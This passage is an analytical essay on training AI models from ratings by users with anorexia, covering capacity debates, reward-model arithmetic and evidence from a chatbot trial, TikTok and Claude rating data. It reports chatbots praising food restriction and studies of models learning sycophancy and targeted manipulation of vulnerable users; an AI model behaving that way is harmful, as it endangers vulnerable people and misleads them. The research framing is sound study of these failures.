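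A diagnosis can also become an excuse for ignoring someone. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the criticism that capacity assessments can be circular, with the assessor presuming that a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia and then not engaging with her reasons. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) gives an example from a hearing in the English court that decides for people who lack capacity. An observer thought that the patient, Pam, spoke eloquently and that the psychiatrists had trouble showing why she lacked capacity, and wondered whether anyone with anorexia could ever be found to have it. The post replies that anorexia can intrude profoundly on thinking about food while leaving other thinking relatively intact. That may well be true, but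 then it is hard to see what Pam could have said that would have counted in her favour.

A survey of psychiatrists gives this worry some support. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Doll and colleagues, 2008), 72% of respondents agreed that treatment refusal comes from the influence of anorexia and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. A psychiatrist who starts from that belief may attribute a patient's refusal to the illness but accept her consent as her own choice. A developer could make the same mistake with Ruth by trusting her rating whenever she disliked praise for restriction and treating it as a symptom whenever she liked it, so that no rating she gave could count against the developer's view.

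Some people with anorexia seem able to make competent decisions about treatment. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, and the standard test gave similar totals. People who think such tests miss altered values can dispute some of the 46 judgements of full capacity, but they would need evidence beyond the diagnosis to dispute them all.

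The hardest cases involve people who have not improved after years of treatment. Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, found a few authors who argue that a small minority with long-term, severe anorexia may be entitled to refuse even life-saving treatment. They reason that someone whose judgement about food is impaired may still be able to judge whether her life is bearable. Courts in England and Wales have considered related questions, and Cave and Tan (2017), in *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, examine cases where it was doubtful that continued inpatient treatment would work.

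These objections show that approval from someone with anorexia shouldn't automatically be dismissed as a product of the illness. They don't show that her approval settles whether a reply was good for her. Patients often resent what anorexia does to the rest of their lives, so their own values can give reason to discount their praise.

### Does later gratitude justify overriding someone?

Defenders of compulsory treatment often point out that patients are grateful afterwards, which psychiatrists call the "thank you" theory. Shah and Basu (2010), in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, cite a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. These are different opinions, since a patient can think treatment helped her and still think nobody had the right to impose it. The range covers psychiatric patients generally,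 so it doesn't give a rate for anorexia.

Patients can approve of the outcome and still resent how others treated them. Shah and Basu report a study in which 83% of patients who regained capacity after treatment approved of it in retrospect, and another in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said they had been violated as a person. In Gardner and colleagues' study, patients who changed their minds about needing hospital felt no less coerced than before, and the researchers found little sign of gratitude. Of the committed patients who had first said they didn't need hospital, 61% still thought so after treatment. Guarda and colleagues also found that patients' views about admission shifted while their feelings of coercion stayed the same.

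Patients' agreement may partly be compliance. Guarda and colleagues warn that their patients may have wanted to please the staff or worried that their answers would affect their discharge. Clausen notes that a patient's attitude could change because their decision-making has improved or because they have given up resisting. Compliance explains Gardner and colleagues' results less well, because they promised confidentiality and questioned people who had already gone home. But every study of gratitude leaves out patients who died or whom researchers couldn't find. Yan and colleagues list later gratitude among the main justifications for coercing young people with anorexia, but only three of the 40 papers they reviewed were empirical.

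The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, gives later approval a more modest role. In his view, if enough patients approve later, this shows that doctors may have been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal", but it doesn't cancel that refusal or turn coercion into consent. His claim is about how much weight a judgement deserves, and it applies to ratings better than the "thank you" theory does. If many users came to regret a kind of praise, that would be a reason to give less weight to their first approval of it, even if they never thanked anyone for doing so. Training on hindsight feedback, meaning ratings given once the consequences are known or simulated, relies on a similar idea.

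For the women Tan and colleagues interviewed, relationships with their parents and clinicians mattered most, more than how much choice they had. Some saw strict supervision as caring. Those who resented it mainly described feeling dismissed, belittled or punished. One said that pressure to gain weight faster than she could tolerate had led to new symptoms. So when Ruth gives a careful reply a thumbs-down because she feels lectured, she may be right that it lectured her. A developer who attributed her reaction to anorexia would lose useful criticism of how the assistant declined to praise her.

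### Deciding in advance

Another option is to ask people before the conflict arises. In an advance statement, a person says while well how they want others to treat them when they are ill. A patient might write that if she starts to relapse, she wants treatment early, even if she objects. Others can then follow her earlier instructions when they conflict with what she says later. In a joint crisis plan, the patient and the clinical team agree on the instructions. Shah and Basu reported in 2010 that these plans reduced compulsory admission and treatment in severe mental illness, although later trials have had mixed results.

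Ruth could do something similar with an assistant. On a good day, she might save an instruction never to congratulate her for eating less, even if she asks. If she later asks anyway and gives the careful reply a thumbs-down, the developer has two of her own judgements to compare. She has also said in advance which one should count, so nobody needs to decide which one reflects her true self.

It's not always clear when someone is well enough to write such a statement. Someone who fell ill in adolescence may have no healthy adult period to write from, and a statement might reflect only a few hours of hope. Another user might save the opposite instruction and ask the assistant to be strict about her eating. To prefer Ruth's instruction to that one, the developer has to judge who is well, and so relies on the health standard again.

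People are also entitled to change their minds. If Ruth can cancel the instruction with a single message, it won't do much on the evenings she wrote it for. If she can't, the assistant holds her to a decision she may have good reason to revise. A waiting period of a day or two might be a reasonable compromise. But only users who already recognise the problem would write such an instruction, so most ratings would remain as hard to interpret as before.

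### What follows for training

When a developer declines to reinforce the praise that Ruth liked, she loses only a little influence over how a future model behaves. She has already had the reply, and nobody detains her or makes her eat. Compulsory treatment needs a very strong justification because it takes away someone's freedom, sometimes by force. Declining to reinforce a reply is much milder, so it may need a weaker justification. The Hastings Center's summary distinguishes overriding a refusal from not simply acquiescing in it. The researchers were discussing treatment, but leaving Ruth's thumbs-up out of training seems closer to not acquiescing. The developer would need good reason to think her approval is a poor guide to whether the reply served her, but wouldn't have to prove that she lacks capacity.

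The critic can answer that this still overrides Ruth. The company asks for her opinion and then decides that it doesn't count on this subject, without telling her, so she can't appeal. Tan and colleagues raise a similar concern about informal pressure on patients. It can be gentler than a legal order, and many of the women preferred it, but it lacks the legal procedure, advocacy and right of appeal that protect people under formal compulsion.

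The decision also affects everyone else who uses the model. Someone dieting on medical advice may want encouragement and get a wary reply instead, because the developer was thinking of people like Ruth. Even a small imposition on each user may add up across millions of users. Ruth may also lose what she wanted, if the next version of the assistant refuses to give it to her.

But using Ruth's rating also affects other people. If her thumbs-up makes the praise more likely, a fifteen-year-old in the early stages of anorexia may receive it without having had a say. The right to refuse treatment gives Ruth authority over her own body, but not over what an assistant tells strangers. Every option open to a developer who trains on user ratings affects those strangers.

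This reply seems strong enough to justify not reinforcing praise for restriction, even when the user sincerely approves. Such praise is bad for health, many patients later change their minds about needing help, and many already say that the illness damages things they care about. The justification is weaker when not all of these reasons apply. For example, someone who has been ill for decades may want to talk about living as well as she can without being pushed toward recovery, and may rate responses accordingly. Her diagnosis alone would not be a good enough reason for a developer to discount those ratings.

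## How approval of harmful replies becomes reward

An assistant can learn to praise people for eating less without anyone at the company thinking it should. If users like Ruth reliably approve of such praise, an accurate reward model will give it a high score.

### From ratings to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and converts scores into chances of winning a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, then

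P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1.4 gives about 80%, and a deficit of 1.4 gives about 20%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 80% of users choose A in a certain kind of conversation, A's score ends up about 1.4 above B's. Developers can treat a thumbs-up in much the same way by applying the function to a single reply's score, so the argument also holds if Ruth saw only one reply.

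Now suppose that her approval has two parts:

present approval = reflective value + the disorder's pull

A reply's reflective value is how good she would judge it to be on reflection. The pull is how much the illness adds to or subtracts from that value tonight. Suppose that on reflection she would rate the praise 1.4 below the careful reply, but the pull raises it by 2.8. She then prefers the praise by 1.4, and the reward model learns that difference. It would learn the same difference from a user who felt no pull and preferred the praise by 1.4 on reflection. More ratings would give a more precise estimate of the sum of reflective value and pull, but they wouldn't show how much each contributes.

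This is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. They prove that any behaviour fits any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person acts. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because if one explanation fits, so does another of similar complexity in which she wants the opposite and systematically acts against her wishes. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that can't be derived from the behaviour.

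Economists have used a similar sum to model temptation. In the main example of *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), someone prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by noon. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest sum of two numbers, one for how she ranked it that morning and one for how much it tempts her. We can't separate the two numbers by looking only at what she eats, but we can if we also know which restaurant she would choose. If she prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, the hamburger must tempt her.

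If Ruth saved an instruction never to congratulate her for eating less, that would be a choice of this kind. But the developer would still need a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, to give that instruction priority over her ratings.

### Bias that survives averaging

In a hypothetical population, 2% of users are vulnerable. When a message invites praise for eating less, 80% of the vulnerable users prefer the validating reply, which gives that praise, and 20% prefer the careful reply. Among other users, 20% prefer the validating reply and 80% prefer the careful one. Suppose also that the vulnerable users would agree with the others on reflection, so the pull of the disorder explains the whole difference.

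It's tempting to treat the vulnerable users' ratings as noise, because there are so few of them. But random errors behave differently. If people press the wrong button a fraction ε of the time, and a share p really prefer the careful reply, the log will show a share of

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p at 80% and ε at 10%, the logged share is 74%. The careful reply's lead shrinks from about 1.4 to 1.0, but it still wins, as it would at any error rate below one half. At one half, the log is evenly split and contains no information about what people prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard correction, which subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. The guide suggests that error rates of 5–20% cover most real annotation.

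The pull reverses the preference in vulnerable users' conversations and has no effect anywhere else. Accidental errors would produce the same ratings from these users only if they pressed the wrong button every time. In the pooled data, though, the pull looks harmless because it raises the validating reply's share of wins only from 20% to 21.2% (2% × 80% plus 98% × 20%), the same increase that a random error rate of 2% would produce.

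The standard correction for that error rate would return the pooled figure to 20%. But in the vulnerable users' conversations, the correction would raise the estimated preference for validation from 80% to about 81%. This is because it assumes that errors pull measured preferences toward an even split, so it moves estimates further from 50%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the general rule for this kind of bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If something shifts a fraction f of the ratings by an amount δ in one direction, it moves the average by f × δ, no matter how many ratings the developer collects. Here that is 2% of 60 percentage points, or 1.2 points. Their paper is about paid raters, who might come to favour immediate emotional validation when they work under distressing conditions. This is a hypothesis,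 and they have not measured the shift, but the arithmetic applies to any consistent bias. The small average is misleading because f could be close to 100% in conversations that contain clear vulnerability cues.

An experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows how methods designed for random noise can fail on patterned errors. The researchers trained a small language model on human preferences after flipping some of the labels. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped them according to reply length, which created a false preference for short replies. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a method that models noise did worse than ordinary training. Length is much easier to spot than a disorder, so the experiment is at most an analogy.

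User ratings may be especially prone to bias because the same person writes the message and judges the reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that this produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does, since a rater who shares the misconception in a message will tend to like a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested the conjecture. If it holds for values as well as beliefs, asking a stranger to rate the reply to Ruth would weaken the effect of her attachment to the illness.

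### A model that gets better on average and worse for the vulnerable

The bias's effect on the finished assistant depends on whether the reward model can distinguish vulnerable users' conversations from other users'. If it can't, it learns a single preference for everyone, which favours the careful reply 79% to 21%. If it can, it learns a separate preference for each group and scores the validating reply higher for vulnerable users.

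The optimisation step then moves the assistant toward high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / 0.5)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The 0.5 is an invented penalty strength, and a smaller number would let the reward change the assistant more. Suppose the assistant initially gives the validating reply 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Vulnerable users prefer that reply by 4 to 1. Dividing the reward by 0.5 doubles the score difference, which squares the 4 to 1 preference to 16 to 1. Multiplying by the starting odds gives 16 to 9, or 64%. For everyone else, the preference of 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 16, and the final odds are 1 to 144, or 0.7%.

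| Share of replies that validate | Before training | Reward model blind to cues | Reward model that reads cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users (2%) | 10% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Other users (98%) | 10% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| All users | 10% | 0.8% | 2% |

With the cue-reading reward model, the overall rate of validating replies falls from 10% to 2%, or from 10,000 to about 1,960 per 100,000 conversations of this kind, with one conversation per user. But the number that go to vulnerable users rises from 200 to 1,280. A team that tracked only the average over ordinary traffic would think the training had worked, while a test made up of messages from vulnerable users would reveal the problem at once.

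The blind reward model would be safer here, but the cue-reading model does better on the usual measure of quality. It correctly predicts which reply a user will prefer 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the blind model. Reward models also usually take the conversation as input along with the reply, as Meta's model of "love" reactions did. Reading cues also makes a reward model useful elsewhere, for example when a beginner and an expert need different explanations.

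The result depends on the invented numbers. The rate for vulnerable users rises only if more than half of them prefer validation. If 40% did, training would cut their rate from 10% to about 5%, though they would still be worse off than everyone else. Patients describe ambivalence, so a figure below half is quite possible for many kinds of message.

The cues must also be strong. If the reward model treats everyone who shows a certain cue alike, vulnerable people must make up more than half of that group before the validating reply gets the higher score. When they are only 2% of users, the cue must be more than 49 times as common in their conversations as in other people's. An interest in dieting would fall far short of that ratio, but several details in a long conversation might reach it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and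 colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn to target vulnerable users when 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies.

The result also depends on how the assistant behaved before training. If it had validated restriction only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise that rate to 1.6% with vulnerable users, instead of 64%. That is still a sixteenfold increase, but training has much less harmful behaviour to amplify when the assistant starts out safe.

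Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar bias in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user had signalled a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So real reward models can favour pleasing replies in some conversations and honest ones in others, as the invented example requires. The study concerned factual errors and doesn't show that the same happens with eating disorders.

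Real reward models can also exaggerate a bias in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of replies, such as flattery. On average, these features correlated positively with the preferences of trained models (+0.36) but weakly negatively with those of people (−0.12). The 64% in the example assumes a reward model that reproduces users' preferences exactly, so it might understate the effect.

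### When more engagement means less welfare

Some developers also train on whether users continue the conversation. But people can keep doing something they would rather stop. A party guest, for example, may finish a bowl of crisps while wishing the host hadn't refilled it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model around this example, in which a company cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour.

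Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user consumes a series of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. While it is still interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The averages over a session are

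welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the reflective self wants to be there, and the second covers the time after the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going.

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0, the average session lasts two items and yields a welfare of 4. If the company makes its content more lastingly interesting, raising q to 0.75, sessions double to four items and welfare rises to 8. If it makes the content more compulsive, raising p to two-thirds, sessions also double to four items, but welfare falls to 2. The company sees the same increase in session length in both cases. If p goes above 0.8, welfare turns negative and the user stops visiting, so engagement collapses suddenly after a long rise.

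Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. The more engaging content is either more compulsive, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very compulsive and all of it has similar value. They suggest checking this by surveying users. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower reported satisfaction, the company should rely less on session length.

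The model fits a user who keeps asking for reassurance late into the night and wishes she had gone to bed. It fits Ruth less well. The harm it describes is lost time, whereas the praise could harm her in a single short exchange. She may also still value the illness on reflection, since Han and colleagues found people's belief in the benefits of anorexia very stable. A satisfaction survey would then have the same bias as her thumbs-up. Finally, users in the model can estimate how a service affects them, so they leave once it makes them worse off. Someone who doesn't believe that her illness is serious might misjudge that effect.

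### What disagreement can reveal

Ruth's illness affects her rating, but the record of that rating doesn't show it except through any cues in the conversation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. The assistant learns from their ratings to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

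The reward model goes wrong here because comparisons record which reply a user prefers but not how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, standard training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The problem is worse for Ruth because her rating favors the less beneficial reply and also doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

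One proposed reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input. The model was tested on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but its input didn't include which question each rater had answered. When it was trained on each half separately, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. When it was trained on both halves together, this fell to 53%, a sign that the ratings depended on something missing from the text.

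The range can also make training more cautious. When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to trick an assistant, compared with 25% under standard training. Its accuracy in judging ordinary helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

This method might flag praise for restriction as contested, for a person to review. But the signal could be faint. In the 2% example, vulnerability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in preferences, and the rest is disagreement within each group. Caution might not lead to the right reply either, because some people strongly dislike the careful one. And if the reward model can detect the cues, the context is no longer hidden, and the model can give the praise a high score with a narrow range.

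Disagreement can also arise because individuals are inconsistent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous either-or ratings can't distinguish this from a lasting split between people. An even result could mean that everyone chooses at random or that two equal camps each stick to opposite answers. Asking the same people twice distinguishes these cases, because only members of a camp would consistently repeat their answers. In the 2% example, if each user's two answers are independent, two different users disagree 33.4% of the time, and one user contradicts herself 32% of the time. A developer would need thousands of repeated ratings to detect a gap that small.

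Repeated ratings are especially unreliable for ambivalent users. If Ruth likes the praise on Monday and hates it on Thursday, the method counts her as inconsistent, just like someone who rates carelessly. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose, which might let some ambivalent users answer more honestly.

Even a perfect measurement of the split wouldn't show which side the developer should follow. Suppose most users like being congratulated on their diets, but 2% are recovering from anorexia and find the congratulations upsetting. The ratings could split the same way as in the worked example, with 80% of the small group on one side and 80% of everyone else on the other. The developer should follow the minority in this case, as with the students who needed Pell Grants. To know that, the developer needs information about the users and what happens to them, which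 the ratings don't contain.

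## What ratings and viewing data from real users show

The worked example used an invented figure of 80% for the share of vulnerable users who prefer a reply that praises them for eating less over a careful one. Records of what real people rate, like and watch give some idea of whether that figure is plausible. A few of these records come from people with eating disorders, but the largest come from general users and don't identify who was ill.

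### Ten days with a chatbot for eating disorders

For *Private Yet Social* (2024), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave 26 women with eating disorders a chatbot called WellnessBot and studied how they used it over ten days. Sixteen of the women had bulimia, six had binge-eating disorder and four had anorexia, though only two of those four had a formal diagnosis. The researchers recruited them through online support communities, so many were probably already looking for help.

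WellnessBot ran on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a supportive mentor. Before the trial, each woman wrote a plan listing her goals, warning signs and ways of coping, which the chatbot drew on when replying. The researchers read the plans and asked for changes where a goal might worsen the disorder. At their request, one woman removed the goal of losing weight, the kind of wish that makes Ruth's ratings hard to interpret.

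Of the 25 women who said how much the chatbot had helped their recovery, 20 chose "helpful" or "very helpful", four were neutral and one chose "not helpful". Twenty-two wanted to keep using chatbots like it. The women valued being able to talk about eating at any hour, without being judged or having to consider a listener's feelings. One found the chatbot better than online communities because she didn't compare herself with other members. Another, who had anorexia, talked to her husband because the chatbot suggested it, and he began looking into hospital treatment.

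The same woman received one of the worst replies in the logs. When she wrote that she was limiting what she ate and found this stressful, the chatbot congratulated her on holding back. In other conversations it celebrated weight loss, implied that some foods were morally better than others, and mistook a common after-effect of starvation for a form of treatment. Choi and colleagues compare its focus on weight to the advice from Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating disorders charity withdrew in 2023.

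No participant questioned these replies in the chat or in the interviews, and none reported any harm from using the chatbot. The researchers had warned participants beforehand that it might give harmful advice. Two of the researchers read the conversations every day, but they planned to step in immediately only if a reply endangered someone's life or encouraged self-harm. In the final interviews, they told participants about the other bad replies. Participants clearly acted on some of the chatbot's advice, as when the woman talked to her husband, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone acted on a harmful reply.

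The trial doesn't quite show that these users approved of harmful replies, because they rated the whole ten days rather than each message. A single score from the woman with anorexia would have covered both the suggestion that brought her husband into her recovery and the praise for restricting. She also hadn't asked for that praise. She had described a struggle, and the chatbot responded by encouraging the illness.

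Choi and colleagues mostly blame misplaced trust. Many participants believed that an AI must be reliable because it has learned from so much data, and one assumed that the data included the experiences of people who had recovered. If this is the whole explanation, participants should rate the replies lower once someone explains what is wrong with them. But people who valued the praise would also have kept quiet. New ratings after the final interviews might have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports none.

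After the trial, participants rated their illness as less threatening and less concerning on a standard questionnaire. The researchers treat this as encouraging, and it may be for someone who feels frightened and hopeless. But people with anorexia often underestimate how serious their own case is, so a chatbot that reduces their concern could harm them and still get good ratings. The trial also had no comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused the change.

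WellnessBot used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often current assistants make mistakes. Audits of current assistants' replies would measure that better. The participants' willingness to trust a friendly chatbot may have changed less.

### What people with eating disorders watch and what they like

TikTok provides evidence on a much larger scale. Its recommendation program chooses an endless stream of short videos to keep each user watching. Unlike an AI assistant, it picks from existing videos and adapts to each user separately, but it learns from similar signals. Liking a video resembles pressing thumbs-up, and watching to the end resembles continuing a conversation, which Meta has used as a signal for its chat characters.

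Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that the app had shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people over one month. About three-quarters of the first group had anorexia. The article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the main results. Compared with the healthy group, people with eating disorders received

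- 146% more videos about appearance
- 142% more videos about exercise
- 335% more videos about dieting
- 4,343% more "toxic" videos, meaning ones that promote eating disorders.

The last figure means about 44 times as many, a ratio that is high partly because healthy people see almost none. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) gives monthly counts for what seems to be the same 42 people with eating disorders. On average, they received 5,871 videos in a month, 39 of which promoted eating disorders. If the same ratio applied here, a healthy person would see about one a month. But half of the group received 13 or fewer, and one person received 157.

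Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report in *TikTok and Eating Disorders* that people with eating disorders were much more likely than healthy people to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them. Likes explained little of this difference. The researchers infer that TikTok's recommendation program responds mainly to passive signals, such as how long someone watches. This seems plausible, but TikTok keeps how the program works secret. The program also uses searches, comments, shares and profile visits, any of which could explain part of the gap.

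If the inference is right, it is mildly reassuring about thumbs-up ratings but worrying about engagement, because people with eating disorders may watch far more of this material than they would deliberately endorse. An assistant trained on whether users keep talking could then pick up a stronger bias than one trained on their ratings. The comparison with Ruth is loose, though. Liking a stranger's dieting video is different from liking praise for something you did yourself, and users may well be more likely to deliberately endorse praise they asked for than a video that appeared unrequested.

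Griffiths and colleagues report that the two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, but that people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. This differs from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which compulsive content lengthens sessions. A developer who looked only at session length would have missed the stronger feeling of compulsion.

#### Interest in recovery and interest in the illness

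People with eating disorders also watch videos about recovery, and TikTok doesn't seem to separate these well from videos that promote the illness. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, people who received more recovery videos also received more pro-disorder ones. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers controlled for how much each person used the app. Labels are part of the problem, since half of the 250 recovery-tagged posts the researchers examined contained something that reinforced eating disorders, such as comparisons of body size.

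The researchers didn't examine which videos came first, so this doesn't prove that watching recovery videos brings on the harmful ones. Interviews give some support for that order. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* said that watching a single video could bring many more like it, and that helpful material could lead to unhelpful material. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* (2026) summarizes interviews with 31 British adults with a current or past eating disorder. Some described a flood of dieting and fitness advertisements after they engaged with material about eating disorders.

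The Loughborough participants also found help in their feeds, including practical advice on recovery and messages that they saved for difficult moments. Some blocked accounts, unfollowed people or reported advertisements to change what they saw. These actions are also feedback, and they can conflict with watch time. For example, someone could watch a weight-loss video to the end and block the account the next day. Actions like blocking probably come closer to reflective judgement than watch time does.

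Engagement with recovery posts is only weak evidence that audiences reward harmful content. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles about TikTok, eating disorders and body image. One study of 1,074 posts about recovering from binge eating found that posts focused on monitoring the body got more views and shares, while posts criticising diet culture got fewer shares. The effects were tiny, with correlations below 0.1. Another study of 200 videos found no significant difference in engagement between informative and misleading ones. Neither study could identify which viewers had an eating disorder.

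#### Whether the feed makes people worse

A feed that matches someone's illness may result from the illness, make it worse, or both. The 2024 comparison by Griffiths and colleagues found that people whose feeds were more skewed had more severe symptoms. But in *Blurring the Boundaries*, the number of pro-disorder videos that people with eating disorders received was unrelated to symptom severity. With 42 people, that analysis could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.41 or more, so it doesn't rule out a weaker link.

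Griffiths and colleagues describe a study that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restriction, and disordered eating and engagement with these videos both increased over time. The analysis didn't separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so this apparent feedback loop may not be real. In short experiments, young women who watched videos about dieting or thinness felt worse about their bodies afterwards. Kruger and colleagues note that most studies in this field recruited young women without a clinical diagnosis, so these results may not apply to people with anorexia.

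### Half a million rated conversations

The best evidence about ratings of an AI assistant comes from general users. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used Claude models to grade the conversations for three risks. The assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that relatives are plotting against them. It might replace the user's values with its own judgment, for example by judging whether their partner is a bad person. Or it might take over the user's personal actions, for example by writing every message they send in a romantic relationship.

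Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of these risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average across all rated conversations. The same pattern appeared across different subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect people rating personal conversations more generously than conversations about computer code.

Ruth's request most resembles the risk to values, because she asks the assistant to tell her that she did well. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted if it isn't authentic to the user's values. This definition doesn't settle Ruth's case, because people dispute whether her pride in restriction is authentic. The researchers avoided judging authenticity for each user by grading conversations for their potential to distort. None of their categories was specific to eating disorders.

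The grading was also approximate. In a check against human graders, the main model's grade was within one step of the human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only when the human answered "severe".

#### Ratings after regret

The researchers also looked for signs that a risk had become real. For example, some users sent a message the assistant had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations with signs of distorted actions like this, or of distorted value judgements, got a thumbs-up far less often than average. But when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, ratings stayed above average.

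This contrast partly reflects how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give worse ratings. They recognised false beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, including remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who says that is likely to press thumbs-up. So the data don't show that distorted actions generally lead to bad ratings, since the researchers would not have counted a person who regretted a message but never said so.

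The finding still matters for feedback because a rating can reflect harm only if the user has noticed it by the time they rate. Someone who sends a clumsy message may notice the harm within minutes. If Ruth comes to regret the praise, it may be after weeks of treatment, when she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people use the thumbs buttons to complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. If so, user ratings could become a riskier source of training data even as the assistant improves.

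#### Would the same users have preferred a better reply?

Each user in the Claude data rated only the conversation they had. People who ask for reassurance and get it may be easy to please, and they might have liked a more careful answer just as much. A higher thumbs-up rate for risky conversations therefore doesn't show that users prefer risky replies to careful ones.

Experiments can deal with this by randomly assigning the kind of reply each person gets. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) did this with people who were considering conflicts in their relationships. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Despite these harmful effects, they rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again,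 at least over a short period and among general participants.

We can't infer from the experiments how strongly Ruth would prefer praise. Her preference could be stronger than the participants', because she may want the restriction itself, or weaker, because she also resents the illness.

#### Does a reward model learn the preference?

High ratings do the most damage if they affect the reward model that steers training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, which they call a preference model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a risky reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which replies supported the risk.

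The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which picks the reply with the highest score from a set of candidates. This shows which replies a reward model scores highly without training a new assistant. Risky replies were picked about as often when the researchers increased the number of candidates. They should have become more common if the reward model had simply learned users' apparent preference for them, and rarer if it had learned to penalise them.

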